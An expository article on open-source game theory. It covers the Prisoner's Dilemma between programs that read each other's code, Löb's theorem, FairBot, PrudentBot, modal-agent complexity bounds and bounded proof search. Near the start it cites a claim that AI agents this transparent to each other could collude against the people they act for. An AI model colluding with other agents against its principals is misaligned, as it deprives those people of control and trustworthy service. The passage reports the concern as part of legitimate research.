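# Simplicity and exploitation in programs that cooperate conditionally

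## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Open-source game theory studies games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other programs' source code before choosing a move. The standard example is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where conventional theory predicts that neither player will cooperate. Programs that can read each other's code, however, can be designed to cooperate in several ways. These designs differ in how much description and logic they need and in how they treat a program that would cooperate with anyone.

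Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, extend the word "program" to model weights, company bylaws and constitutions, as long as each side can see the other's inner workings. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, regards games between such programs as a natural model of AI agents that transact with one another, and adds that agents this transparent to each other could also collude against the people they act for.

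### The game and its program version

The Prisoner's Dilemma goes back to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in succession, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry recounts. In the one-shot version two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). The payoffs to a player are:

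| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 2 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 3 | P = 1 |

Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. With these numbers, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). This makes mutual defection the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Each player then gets 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

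In the program version, player 1 writes a program A and player 2 writes a program B. A computer runs each program with the other's source code as input and takes the outputs, A(B) and B(A), as the moves. The payoffs stay the same, but a player's choice of program can now affect the opponent's move, because the opponent's program reads it. The argument for defection relied on the other player's move being fixed, which is no longer the case.

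*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the solution concept. U₁(A, B) and U₂(A, B) are the payoffs to players 1 and 2 when they submit programs A and B, respectively. The pair (A, B) is a program equilibrium if no program A′ gives U₁(A′, B) > U₁(A, B) and no program B′ gives U₂(A, B′) > U₂(A, B). A program equilibrium is thus a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

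This definition allows ties, in which another program earns exactly as much as the one submitted. An equilibrium with such ties is weak, while in a strict equilibrium every other program earns less. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) instead uses the strict definition, under which replacing either program "would decrease its expected payoff". The difference matters because a player can leave a weak equilibrium without earning less, and once players have done so, a program that would have done badly against the original pair may start to do well.

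The two shortest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium because no program can earn more than 1 against DefectBot. The equilibrium is weak because every program that defects against DefectBot also earns 1.

### Cooperation between exact copies

The earliest cooperative design, CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can refer to its own full text through a standard technique called quining. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz later proved that a pair of them is a program equilibrium. Two copies cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the deviator earns at most P = 1. The equilibrium is strict because any change to the program,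 however slight, lowers the deviator's payoff by at least 1.

That strictness also makes CliqueBot fragile. Critch points out that adding a single comment, which has no effect on what the program does, is enough to turn cooperation into defection. Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee specified his as a formula in recursion theory. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues observe in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the two programs, run through a suitable interpreter, would have defected against each other, even though Howard and McAfee had the same idea for the same reason. A designer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but then two programs could cooperate only if their designers had anticipated each other. This kind of cooperation needs an agreement before the game, which strangers in a one-shot game have no opportunity to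 make.

A more useful program would respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. It could find out by running the opponent's code, but if both programs do this, neither finishes, because the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. A program can sometimes avoid this by proving what the opponent will do without running it.

### Löb's theorem

The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard formal system for reasoning about the natural numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program outputs and about what PA itself can prove. "PA ⊢ φ" is a claim, made from outside the system, that a PA proof of the sentence φ exists, while "□φ" is a sentence inside the system which states that some number codes a PA proof of φ.

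Martin Löb proved the following in 1955:

> If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then it can prove φ. PA therefore proves these implications only for sentences it can prove anyway. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA believes the implication for every sentence φ, and might expect PA to prove it every time.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add the axiom "not φ" to PA. The enlarged system then proves that PA has no proof of φ ("not □φ"). It can also prove that if PA has no proof of φ, adding "not φ" to PA does not produce a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. But PA plus "not φ" is inconsistent only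 if PA proves φ, so PA proves φ.

### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X exactly when it can prove in PA that X cooperates with FairBot:

> FairBot(X) = C if and only if □[X(FairBot) = C].

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that PA proves only true statements. FairBot cooperates only when it finds a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates, so if PA is sound, the opponent does cooperate.

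It is much less clear what FairBot does against a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which is consistent with mutual cooperation and, on the face of it, with mutual defection. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA has a proof of φ, then FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes φ true. PA can prove this from the source code, so PA ⊢ (□φ → φ). By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ, so both copies find a proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, whose draft *loebian cooperation version 2* describes the same program game.

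This version of the proof uses the fact that both players run the same program, and for that reason it might seem to offer little more than CliqueBot does. Barasz and colleagues therefore give a second proof for two separately written programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves each of these lines:

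1. □A → B, and □B → A. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of a conjunction yields a proof of each part.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

The argument does not involve comparing the two programs' source code. A FairBot in BASIC cooperates with a FairBot specified in recursion theory, a difference that prevents CliqueBots from cooperating. The two FairBots need not search for proofs in the same formal system. It is enough that some common system can carry out the five steps and that each program's own system proves everything the common one does. In an extreme case given by Barasz and colleagues, a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent cooperates with one that uses PA plus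 the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

The outcome depends on which move a successful proof triggers. Duclaux and colleagues study a variant of FairBot that cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects. This program defects against itself, although it sounds at least as friendly as FairBot, because swapping cooperation and defection throughout the proof above gives an equally valid proof of mutual defection. They also used the proof assistant Lean to verify that a version of FairBot that searches only proofs up to length k cooperates with itself when k is large enough.

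A pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. Suppose one player switches to another program. If the remaining FairBot cooperates with the new program, that program must be cooperating too, so the player still earns R = 2. If FairBot defects, the player earns at most P = 1. No switch improves the player's payoff, but the equilibrium is weak, whereas CliqueBot's was strict, because some other programs also earn 2 against FairBot, including CooperateBot, the simplest program of all.

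### PrudentBot and the table of outcomes

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, since PA easily proves that a program which always cooperates will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, because CooperateBot would have cooperated anyway. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent X exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
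- PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, proves that X defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. It also cooperates with FairBot and with itself, by another application of Löb's theorem that relies on the stronger system in the second condition.

The table gives the moves for every pairing of the four programs, with the row program's move first and the payoffs in brackets. These entries hold for programs that can search proofs of any length.

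| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C (2, 2) | C, D (0, 3) | C, C (2, 2) | C, D (0, 3) |
| **DefectBot** | D, C (3, 0) | D, D (1, 1) | D, D (1, 1) | D, D (1, 1) |
| **FairBot** | C, C (2, 2) | D, D (1, 1) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C (3, 0) | D, D (1, 1) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |

The rows for FairBot and PrudentBot differ only in the cell for CooperateBot. The two programs earn the same payoffs against DefectBot, each other and their own copies.

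### Two meanings of exploitability

FairBot is not exploitable, because no program can defect against it and receive cooperation in return. Its weakness, if it is one, is that it does not exploit CooperateBot, which is exploitable. In that one cell, FairBot earns R = 2 where it could have earned T = 3, so it forgoes T − R = 1.

Other programs also have some of these properties without the others. DefectBot is unexploitable and exploits CooperateBot, but it never achieves mutual cooperation. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, and it defects against CooperateBot only because it defects against everything except its own copies. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore describe FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a flaw that CliqueBot avoids.

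If a fraction q of their opponents are CooperateBots, FairBot earns on average q less per game than PrudentBot. The difference is 0.1 when one opponent in ten is a CooperateBot and zero when none are. PrudentBot earns 1 more against a CooperateBot than FairBot does, but the CooperateBot receives 0 instead of the 2 it would get against FairBot.

### Choosing among equilibria

Many different pairs of programs can be in equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, as are a pair of CliqueBots and a pair of FairBots. Tennenholtz proved more generally that players can obtain, in some program equilibrium, any payoffs that a pair of possibly randomised actions can produce, as long as each player receives at least what the opponent cannot prevent them from getting. In this game that minimum is 1. In one such equilibrium, player 2 always cooperates while player 1 cooperates half the time, for average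 payoffs of 2.5 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Neither player can gain by deviating from programs that enforce this arrangement, but few people would expect two strangers to arrive at it independently.

Designers who cannot talk beforehand need another way to settle on compatible programs. One way is to use a focal point, an option that each expects the others to choose because it stands out. Simplicity is a natural way for a program to stand out, since the simplest program that does a job may be the one that separate designers are most likely to find and to expect each other to choose.

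FairBot has one condition where PrudentBot has two, and it needs only one formal system, so a preference for simplicity seems to favor it. But which program is simplest depends on what the program has to do. If only brevity matters, CooperateBot and DefectBot are simpler still. If the program must also gain the extra 1 from exploiting CooperateBot, FairBot doesn't qualify, however short it is. An argument from simplicity therefore has to specify the measure of simplicity and show which design it selects. That design may not last. CooperateBot does as well against FairBot as FairBot does, so CooperateBots may spread among FairBots, and both DefectBot and PrudentBot can then exploit them. Even a stable design may not be the one we want, which depends on whether it is acceptable to exploit a program that would cooperate with anyone.

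## How much more description exploitation needs

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so length alone cannot show whether FairBot is simpler than PrudentBot. Provability logic provides two measures of complexity that do not depend on a programming language. By both measures, any program that cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot must be more complex than FairBot. These results assume that programs can search through proofs of any length.

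### Modal agents, rank and depth

Two more symbols are needed. ⊤ stands for a trivially true sentence and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence □⊥ therefore states that PA is inconsistent, and PA+1 is PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥. If X(Y) abbreviates "X cooperates with Y", four short formulas define the four programs:

> CB(X) ↔ ⊤
>
> DB(X) ↔ ⊥
>
> FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)
>
> PB(X) ↔ □(X(PB) ∧ (X(DB) → □⊥))

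The last formula compresses PrudentBot's two conditions into one. Its second half, X(DB) → □⊥, means that X cooperates with DefectBot only if PA is inconsistent. Equivalently, if PA is consistent, X defects against DefectBot. PA proves this conditional exactly when PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

Barasz and colleagues call a program a modal agent if a formula of this kind determines its move. The formula may refer to what the opponent does against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Every such reference must be inside a □, so the agent's move depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent.

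An agent has rank 0 if its formula mentions no other agents, and rank k if it mentions only agents of rank below k. Modal depth is the number of boxes nested inside one another. CooperateBot and DefectBot have rank 0 and depth 0. FairBot has rank 0 and depth 1. PrudentBot has rank 1, because its formula mentions DefectBot, and depth 2, because □⊥ appears inside another □.

Modal agents respond only to behaviour. If PA proves that two opponents make the same move against every program, a modal agent treats them the same way. CliqueBot compares source code, so it is not a modal agent and has no rank or depth.

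The formulas determine the outcome of every match between modal agents. Two of the paper's authors wrote a computer program that computes these outcomes, but they can also be calculated by hand. The calculation assigns each sentence a truth value at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its one rule is that □φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level. No level lies below 0, so every □ sentence is true there, as it would be if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. The values stop changing after a few levels, and the final value gives the agent's actual move. PA proves a sentence if it is true at all levels. PA+1 proves it if it is true from level 1 upwards, and PA+2 (PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent) proves it if it is true from level 2 upwards.

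In the simple case of FairBot against DefectBot, the formula gives FB(DB) ↔ □DB(FB). Since DB(FB) is false, FB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥, which is true at level 0 and false from level 1 on. FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot, and PA+1 can prove this but PA cannot. The table lists the moves that matter in what follows.

| Move of | Against | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
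| FairBot | CooperateBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot | DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot | FairBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | PrudentBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot | CooperateBot | C | C | D |

### Why an agent of rank 0 cannot do it

An agent that looks only at how its opponent treats it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot. By Theorem 4.10 of Barasz and colleagues, if X is a modal agent of rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

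An agent of rank 0 has a formula φ with a single input, the opponent's move against it, so X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X)) for every opponent Z. The proof takes five steps:

1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so the input is ⊤ and PA ⊢ X(CB) ↔ φ(⊤).
2. FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves X(FB), so the input is □X(FB) and PA ⊢ X(FB) ↔ φ(□X(FB)).
3. By assumption PA proves X(FB). PA can check its own proofs, so it also proves that such a proof exists: PA ⊢ □X(FB).
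4. PA therefore proves that □X(FB) and ⊤ are equivalent, and replacing one with the other inside φ makes no difference: PA ⊢ φ(□X(FB)) ↔ φ(⊤).
5. Steps 1, 2 and 4 together give PA ⊢ X(FB) ↔ X(CB). Since PA proves X(FB), it proves X(CB).

FairBot cooperates with X because it has found a proof that X cooperates with it, and anyone can check that proof in PA. FairBot therefore provably cooperates with X, as CooperateBot does, so a formula whose only input is whether the opponent provably cooperates with X cannot distinguish the two programs.

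Assuming that X *provably* cooperates with FairBot is no stronger than assuming that the two cooperate with each other, because FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X does. If X cooperated but PA could not prove it, FairBot would defect and X would earn S = 0.

### Why PrudentBot consults DefectBot, and why it needs PA+1

FairBot and CooperateBot make the same move against X, but only FairBot defects against DefectBot. An agent that can also check how its opponent plays against DefectBot can therefore tell the two apart. Another program that FairBot defects against might also work, but none is shorter than DefectBot.

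FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA can't prove that FairBot defects. To do so, PA would have to prove that it has no proof of DefectBot's cooperation. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so PA would be proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. PA+1 can finish the argument in one step because it assumes that PA is consistent.

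If PrudentBot used PA for both of its conditions, it would reject FairBot for this reason. It would also reject its own copies, because PrudentBot's defection against DefectBot likewise rests on the absence of a proof, which PA could not establish.

Using PA+1 for both conditions would not help. The program would then defect against DefectBot because PA+1 has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Only PA+2 could confirm that no such proof exists, so two copies would again fail each other's test. The system that checks the opponent's play against DefectBot has to be stronger than the one that checks for cooperation. It can be much stronger, and Barasz and colleagues note that a bigger gap lets the program cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe.

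With the gap in place, PA proves that FairBot meets the second half of PrudentBot's formula, which leaves only the first half, PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB). FairBot's formula gives FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). These two statements have the same form as those for a match between two FairBots, so Löb's theorem again yields mutual cooperation. Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's formula reduces to □□⊥, the claim that PA proves its own inconsistency. If PA is sound, that claim is false, so PrudentBot defects.

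### Why one layer of boxes is not enough

PrudentBot has the lowest rank it can, since rank 0 is impossible. We can see from the levels that an agent of depth 1 could not do the same job, even if it consulted many other programs, each through a single □.

Suppose that X has depth 1, that PA proves X cooperates with FairBot, and that X defects against CooperateBot. Each □ in X's formula applies to statements about the opponent's moves that contain no further boxes, so its value at level 1 depends only on the opponent's moves at level 0. FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with every program at level 0, including DefectBot. X therefore makes the same move against both at level 1. That move is cooperation, because PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.

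CooperateBot's moves are the same at every level, so any □ statement about them has the same truth value at every level from 1 up. An agent of depth 1 that cooperates with CooperateBot at level 1 therefore cooperates with it at every higher level, which contradicts the assumption.

The second layer of boxes in PrudentBot's formula is the □⊥, which separates level 0 from the other levels. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at level 0, and the □⊥ lets PrudentBot disregard that cooperation. An agent that cooperates with FairBot and exploits CooperateBot therefore needs at least rank 1 and depth 2, which are PrudentBot's exact values.

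### Is FairBot the only simple program that cooperates safely?

The two bounds show how much more description PrudentBot needs than FairBot. A preference for simplicity could still fail to select FairBot if many other safe cooperators were equally simple. The 2026 forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether every unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself is FairBot under another description.

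Different descriptions of FairBot keep appearing. In *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, a player "betrays" another if it defects even though there is a proof that the other cooperates, and a fair player defects exactly when it cannot rule out that its opponent betrays it. If P stands for the agent's own cooperation and Q for the opponent's, this rule is P ↔ □(□P → Q), which the post credits to James Payor. As written, the rule has depth 2, but Löb's theorem shows that it is equivalent to FairBot's P ↔ □Q. An agent's depth therefore has to be defined as the depth of its simplest formula.

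The longer formula is easier to reason about, because mutual cooperation with a fair opponent can be proved without Löb's theorem. A fair player never betrays anyone, because it cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent will. So if PA proves that the opponent is fair, it also proves that no betrayal will occur, and the player using the longer formula cooperates.

A comment on the uniqueness question answers it for depth 1, where FairBot is the only one up to equivalence. The result is informal, and the commenter worked it out with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, but it is short enough to check by hand.

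An agent of rank 0 and depth 1 can use only □Q, □¬Q and □⊥. If PA is inconsistent, all of them are true. If PA is consistent, □⊥ is false, and PA proves that the opponent cooperates, proves that it defects, or proves neither. The agent needs a move for each of these four situations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 agents up to equivalence.

Safety removes most of them. An agent that cooperates when PA proves that its opponent defects loses to DefectBot. An agent that cooperates when PA proves neither loses to a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, because that program in fact defects but PA cannot prove it. A safe agent must therefore defect in both situations. It is free to choose in the other two, which leaves four candidates:

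| Formula | When the agent cooperates | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | Never | Defects |
| □⊥ | If PA is inconsistent | Defects |
| □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ | If PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and PA is consistent | Defects |
| □Q | If PA proves that the opponent cooperates | Cooperates |

The first candidate is DefectBot, and the second acts like DefectBot as long as PA is consistent. The third resembles FairBot but also requires PA to be consistent before it cooperates, which prevents it from cooperating with itself. If PA proved that it cooperates with its copy, PA would also prove its own consistency. PA cannot prove this, so both copies defect. The third candidate does cooperate with a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. Only □Q, which is FairBot, cooperates with its own copy.

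Uniqueness fails at depth 2. The comment's counterexample is the agent P ↔ □□Q, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It is safe because PA is sound. If PA proves that a proof of Q exists, then one does exist, so Q is true. The agent also cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem. But it is not equivalent to FairBot, because PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against this agent. The agent's move against DefectBot is □□⊥, which is still true at level 1, so PA+1 cannot prove that the agent defects without proving its own consistency. Agents with three or more boxes in front of Q are also counterexamples, as is a FairBot that uses PA+1.

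The extra designs do little to weaken FairBot as a focal point. Agents of the form □Q, □□Q, □□□Q and so on all cooperate with one another, so designers who picked different ones would still get mutual cooperation. FairBot's safety is also the easiest to certify. Proving that an agent is unexploitable requires proving that it defects against DefectBot, and PA+1 can prove this for FairBot but not for □□Q. A designer worried about meeting PrudentBot therefore has a reason to prefer FairBot to the more deeply nested agents.

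### Exploiting CooperateBot without a third program

Some readers have found PrudentBot's check contrived, because it is not obvious why a program's conduct against DefectBot should matter in its match against PrudentBot. Several proposed programs are meant to exploit CooperateBot by examining only the current match.

One design uses two proof systems, for instance PA and the stronger PA+1. The agent cooperates if PA+1 proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA does not. Otherwise it defects. As a formula, this is P ↔ ¬□Q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → Q), which has rank 0 and depth 2. The agent exploits opponents that PA proves will cooperate, including CooperateBot. It is safe because PA+1 is sound.

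It also cooperates with its own copies. Let φ be the sentence that one copy cooperates with the other. One condition for φ is that PA does not prove φ. If PA did prove φ, it would also prove that it has no proof of φ, and therefore that it is consistent, which is impossible unless PA is inconsistent. PA+1 can formalize this argument, so it proves that PA has no proof of φ. The only other condition for φ is that PA+1 proves φ, so PA+1 proves "if φ is provable in PA+1, then φ". Löb's theorem, applied to PA+1, gives φ.

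This agent is simpler than PrudentBot by rank and avoids the hypothetical match with DefectBot, but it does not cooperate with FairBot. If FairBot cooperated, it would have found a proof that PA can check, and the agent would defect as it does against CooperateBot. FairBot therefore has no proof that the agent cooperates, so both defect and earn 1 each. The same happens against PrudentBot. The design works only among programs whose cooperation PA cannot confirm, which excludes the simplest safe cooperator.

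A comment on the 2026 post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposes SharkBot, which adds a condition to Payor's version of FairBot: it must be possible that the opponent would defect if SharkBot provably defected. The condition targets opponents that keep cooperating even when they could prove that SharkBot will defect. The commenter was "pretty sure" that SharkBot would cooperate with itself and with FairBot and would defect against CooperateBot.

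Theorem 4.10 rules that combination out. SharkBot's formula mentions its own move as well as its opponent's, but Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind still has rank 0. The problem is the word "possible", which means that PA cannot refute the statement. That implies that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, so FairBot never finds a proof that SharkBot cooperates, and FairBot defects. If the condition is written as ¬□¬(□¬P → ¬Q), SharkBot does even worse than the two-system agent. It cooperates with FairBot while FairBot defects, so it is not safe, and two copies of it defect against each other. A reply in the same discussion suggested that limits on proof length might make the idea work, because a program can check the claim "we found no short proof".

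Another version of PrudentBot, proposed in the same discussion, has the same author as *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*. It cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate given a proof that PrudentBot cooperates and defect given a proof that PrudentBot defects. This is perhaps the most natural statement of the condition a prudent player should check. The author later tried the program against FairBot and found that the proof of cooperation needed a consistency assumption inside the imagined match, where none was available. The author wrote that the problem "seems fatal", and it offered some intuition for why the original PrudentBot has to check something in PA+1.

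Theorem 4.10 explains why none of these designs replaces PrudentBot. An agent that searches for proofs of any length and reasons only about the present match must give up either cooperation with FairBot or the gain from exploiting CooperateBot. To get both, an agent with this kind of proof search needs to consider some third program, though the choice of DefectBot may be arbitrary.

By contrast, a designer can always add the requirement that a program cooperate with its own copies. *Modal SAT Self Cooperation* considers lists of agents that should cooperate with a program and agents that the program should defect against. If any modal agent satisfies such a list, then another one satisfies it and also cooperates with itself. The construction puts three rules before the original agent to test how the opponent plays against CooperateBot and two auxiliary programs. These rules add a lot of complexity.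 Even when the list contains only FairBot to cooperate with and CooperateBot to defect against, they already contain five nested boxes, while PrudentBot meets the same requirements with two.

### The extra check does not always pay

PrudentBot's additional description earns it 1 more than FairBot against CooperateBot, but it earns less than FairBot against some other opponents. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents ever act differently against a modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. Their example of a perverse opponent is TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot.

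A less perverse case comes from a misunderstanding of JustBot, which the paper defines as a program that cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. A reader of *Is there only one FairBot?* assumed from the name that JustBot would test how X treats CooperateBot. Such a program would have rank 1 and depth 1. It would cooperate with FairBot, and each would get 2 points. It and PrudentBot would defect against each other, and each would get 1 point. Because PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, it gets 1 point less than FairBot does against this program, which is exactly the advantage it has over FairBot against a CooperateBot.

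Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a naturally arising TrollBot or JustBot. They expect opponents either to ignore predictions, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, or to respond to how the other player will treat them. If they are right, PrudentBot is good enough in practice. But their expectation is an assumption about which programs people write, and no theorem supports it.

JustBot, as the paper defines it, also shows that safety depends on which opponents an agent faces. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents cannot distinguish it from FairBot. But a program that compares source code can easily exploit it by cooperating with FairBot's exact text and defecting against everything else.

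### The simplest program for each requirement

Each added requirement selects a different program. "Safe" here means unexploitable by any program, modal or not.

| Requirement | Simplest program | Rank | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, and cooperates with exact copies | CliqueBot | none | none |
| Safe, and cooperates with rewritten versions of itself | FairBot | 0 | 1 |
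| All that, and exploits CooperateBot | Two-system agent | 0 | 2 |
| All that, and cooperates with FairBot | PrudentBot | 1 | 2 |

CliqueBot's place in the table is based on its code length, because it is not a modal agent. The two-system agent's place is based on its rank and on the result that no agent of rank 0 and depth 1 meets the requirement. PrudentBot's place is the best supported, because the bounds on rank and depth both apply to it.

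A program does not always have to be longer to exploit others, since CliqueBot also defects against CooperateBot. An exploiting program needs the extra length only when it must also cooperate with programs its designer has never seen. It then has to distinguish opponents that cooperate because of what it does from those that would cooperate anyway, which FairBot never has to do.

The differences in length between these designs change when they are written as program code. A comment under *Is there only one FairBot?* contains versions of several of them in a Lisp-like language whose runtime gives each program its own source code and has a built-in command, `prove`, that searches for proofs. In that language, CliqueBot is one line that tests whether two texts are equal, and FairBot is one line that calls `prove` with the opponent's code applied to FairBot's. PrudentBot would need a second call,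 the text of DefectBot, and a way to tell the prover to assume that PA is consistent.

FairBot's single line does almost all its work by calling `prove`. The commenter notes that a more basic contest would require entrants to write their own prover. The prover would not have to be good, but it must always stop and never confirm a false claim. To be useful against other FairBots, it should also recognise calls to a prover inside the code it examines. FairBot would then grow by the length of a theorem prover, while CliqueBot would still be one line. PrudentBot would need much the same prover, so the *relative* difference in length between PrudentBot and FairBot would shrink as the difference between FairBot and CliqueBot grew.

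A FairBot can also work without proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) studies programs that run their opponent's code, which are much easier to implement than proof-based ones. The basic version simulates the opponent and copies its move, but with a small probability it cooperates immediately, so that two such programs do not simulate each other forever. DefectBot exploits it when it cooperates immediately, so it falls short of strict safety by an amount the designer can make as small as desired.

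Any ranking by length therefore holds only for a given language. Translating programs from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed amount to their length, roughly the size of an interpreter. But an interpreter is far longer than the one or two lines by which FairBot and PrudentBot differ. A language could even offer PrudentBot as a single built-in command. Designers who rely on brevity to arrive at the same program must first expect each other to use the same language, or at least to count the same operations as basic.

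## What limits on proof search do to each design

Nobody could run FairBot as described so far, because its search never ends when no proof exists. A runnable version, FairBot(k), checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none shows that the opponent cooperates. If k is large enough, FairBot(k) still cooperates with its own copies. The corresponding PrudentBot(k) remains unexploitable and still exploits CooperateBot, but whether it cooperates with FairBot(k) or with itself depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

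### FairBot with a limited search

If the limit is too small, FairBot behaves like DefectBot. No useful proof fits into 10 characters, so FairBot(10) defects even against CooperateBot. A billion characters, around 200,000 pages, would be ample. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give this as a generous ceiling for proving that a program like DefectBot always makes the same move. FairBot(k) cannot be exploited at any k, because a short proof is as reliable as a long one.

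Two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate with each other when k is large. This is harder to see because each searches for a proof that the other cooperates, which depends on the other's search, and so on. This regress seems bound to use up the k characters, after which both would defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% wrongly expected the search to run out.

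### The bounded form of Löb's theorem

Let □ₖφ mean that PA has a proof of φ with at most k characters, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* contains the original theorem. Duclaux and colleagues use it in this form:

Suppose PA proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k above some number. Then there is a threshold above which PA proves p(k) in at most k characters.

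The theorem relies on one proof being able to cover every k. Such a proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing k out, which takes about log₂ k binary digits. A limit of one million takes only 20 digits to write, which leaves plenty of room for the proof.

The argument uses a second, smaller limit g, which grows faster than log k but much more slowly than k.

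1. Construct a sentence ψ(k) which states: "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g characters, then p(k)". A standard technique makes this self-reference possible, much as quining lets a program refer to its own code.
2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. PA can check it, so PA can also prove that it exists. Combining the two gives a proof of p(k) that is still shorter than k characters.
3. By the theorem's assumption, a proof of p(k) that short makes p(k) true. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g characters, then p(k) holds. This is what ψ(k) states, so PA has now proved ψ(k) for all large k.
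4. That proof has a fixed length, and applying it to one k adds only about log k characters. The result fits within g characters.
5. ψ(k) therefore has a proof of at most g characters, and p(k) follows by step 3.

FairBot(k) meets the assumption for the same reason the unlimited FairBot does, so two copies cooperate for every k above the threshold. The theorem does not give the threshold's value.

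Step 2 depends on how many characters PA needs to confirm that a proof exists. The original paper estimated that this number is roughly proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for their own proof system. This bound is enough because step 2 can work with proofs whose length is only a power of log k. With it, FairBot(k)'s cooperation with itself is a theorem that relies on no unproved assumptions about efficiency. Proving the bound takes about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines in their Lean development.

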